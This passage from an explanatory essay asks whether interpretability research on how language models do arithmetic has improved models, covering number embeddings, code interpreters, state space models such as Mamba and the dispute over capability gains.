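The benefits would be greatest in text with many numbers. The numbers in a table from WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, took about 149 tokens on average with FoNE, compared with about 330 with one token per digit. A model that reads large spreadsheets could therefore save a lot of computation, even if it never had to multiply.

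Similar designs are still appearing in research, such as the number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, from October 2026.

### Code and long reasoning

A model can get exact answers without better internal arithmetic. If it has a code interpreter and a user asks for 4,718 × 9,236, it can write a one-line program. The interpreter runs it and returns 43,575,448, which the model copies into its answer. The model has to recognize the calculation and copy the digits correctly, but it does not have to carry digits itself.

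Researchers were connecting language models to outside tools by 2022, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a code interpreter in 2023. McLeish and colleagues assumed this alternative was available in 2024, when they wrote that even large commercial models fail on large numbers "without a code interpreter". They also cited their own earlier work, in which models with code interpreters still made mistakes on algorithmic tasks.

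The other method is to write out a long chain of reasoning, which can take thousands of tokens per problem. Without it, none of the leading models Kreitner and colleagues tested scored above 0.6 on multiplication, division, powers or standard deviation, on a scale where 1 means every significant digit was right.

Scratchpads and tool use did not come from research on how models add. Nye and colleagues had models write their working on a scratchpad in 2021, and tool use was under way by 2022, both before the analysis of modular addition appeared.

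The inventors of number embeddings don't regard these methods as a full solution. Zhou and colleagues call code a useful workaround, and Kreitner and colleagues call tools and reasoning "crutches". Both teams are promoting an alternative, but they have a point about calculations that a model makes in passing. A model reading a financial report may need to detect that a total looks wrong before it has any reason to run a program. When a user explicitly asks for a calculation, though, a code interpreter can already do it exactly, so developers have little reason to redesign a model's number tokens.

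### The dispute over capability gains

Whether explaining models helps to improve them matters beyond arithmetic, because many researchers study models' internals to make AI safer, for example by detecting deception. If their findings also help companies build more capable models, publishing those findings could speed up development of the systems the researchers worry about. AI safety researchers disagree about how seriously to take this risk.

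Sceptics accept that inventors have sometimes credited interpretability with an improvement, but argue that these improvements have not lasted in state-of-the-art models. They see this as an example of computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods that build in human knowledge. On this view, a specially designed component may help a small model but become unnecessary in a larger one. Attention, residual connections, normalization and better positional embeddings are exceptions.

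The last of these exceptions is relevant to Abacus embeddings, which are positional embeddings. But the positional embeddings that lasted, such as RoPE, apply to all text, while Abacus embeddings apply only to digits. The bitter lesson is therefore more likely to hold for Abacus embeddings, particularly if larger models learn to line up digits without help.

The sceptics also concede that a poor record so far is not enough to show that publishing every finding is safe. Very few improvements of any kind last, so past failures are weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single lasting success could have a very large effect.

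### The comparison with H3, Hyena and Mamba

The best-known counterexample is a series of alternatives to the transformer. With attention, every token can look back at every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the cost. A state space model instead keeps a running memory of fixed size and updates it at each token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the current token and hₜ is the memory. Early versions used the same A and B for every token. They were fast, but poor at tasks such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and repeating what came after it.

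Induction heads do this in transformers. The December 2022 paper that introduced H3, a state space design, cited research on induction heads as an inspiration and used related tasks to identify what state space models lacked. The Hyena paper built on H3 and credited the same research.

Mamba, published in December 2023, made A and B depend on the current token. When Aₜ is close to zero and Bₜ is large, the new token replaces what was in memory. When Aₜ is close to one and Bₜ is close to zero, the token leaves the memory almost unchanged. Mamba matched strong transformers trained with the same amount of computation and needed less computation to generate text, although its fixed-size memory limits how much text it can copy exactly.

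By the six questions, the evidence of influence is stronger for this series than for most of the arithmetic fixes. The dates are consistent with influence, and the inventors cite the finding and explain how it helped them. But they used it to choose test tasks and did not copy the circuit. State space models already had their own line of research, and engineers had long tested designs on simple tasks, so someone might well have found the same weakness without knowing about induction heads.

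The series differs most from the arithmetic fixes in how widely others adopted it. In 2024, the company AI21 released Jamba, a large language model that combines Mamba layers with attention. Even some sceptics conceded that Mamba had weakened their case.

The discovery of induction heads also contributed to index hints, so it influenced both an arithmetic fix and a new family of architectures, even though it isn't about arithmetic. A general ability such as copying from earlier text is useful in almost every task, so explaining it has many more possible applications than explaining how one model adds 36 and 59.

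Other researchers think the debate should focus less on new architectures. They point to simpler observations about models' internals that have helped make models faster, and that can be made without reverse-engineering a whole computation. For example, many neurons are inactive for any given token and can be skipped.

### Science and repair

Interpretability can be useful without improving the next generation of models. Belinkov (2025) argued in a November talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, that it is valuable for scientific insight, for repairing models efficiently and for monitoring what they can do. Belinkov worked on both the causal trace of GPT-J and the bag-of-heuristics study.

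He used arithmetic as his example of insight. The heuristics suggest that models do something between memorizing answers and learning a general rule, and they may do the same in other tasks. A result like this can be valuable even if nobody builds anything with it.

His examples of repair came from elsewhere. In one, his team removed sensitive information from a model without retraining it. They translated individual neurons into the words each one favours, lowered the scores of the words they wanted to remove, and converted the result back into the model's weights. In another, they compared how a model counts things in pictures and in text, then partly closed the gap between the two by changing the model's internal activity as it ran.

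Belinkov acknowledged that interpretability research takes a lot of work and has mostly dealt with simple tasks and small models. It has not stopped models from making silly mistakes, such as saying that half a decade is 2.5 years.

Research on arithmetic gives only modest evidence that explaining how a model works helps to repair it efficiently. The experiment that fine-tuned 32 attention heads in LLaMA2-7B had no comparison with randomly chosen heads, and an ordinary probe corrected Qwen3-4B's digits almost as well as the method based on the geometric account.

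Neel Nanda, lead author of the study of modular addition, now gives a general reason to insist on such comparisons in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team moved away from attempting near-complete reverse-engineering of models because simple methods tested on concrete tasks had proved more useful. Arithmetic suits that kind of test because every answer is either right or wrong and researchers can generate as many new problems as they need.

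Arithmetic is less suited to settling the dispute about capability gains. It does show that researchers can explain a skill in considerable detail while the improvements people use come from elsewhere. But arithmetic is unusual because calculators already do it exactly. Even a perfect internal fix would compete with them, so poor uptake is weak evidence of what a comparable finding would do for a skill with no such substitute, such as planning.

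The sample is also small. Only four fixes in the table drew even partly on a finding about models' internals: index hints, the training of selected heads, FoNE and the running-sum loss. If each had an independent 10% chance of reaching widely used models, a high success rate for any kind of machine-learning research, there would still be a chance of about 66% (0.9⁴) that none of them did.
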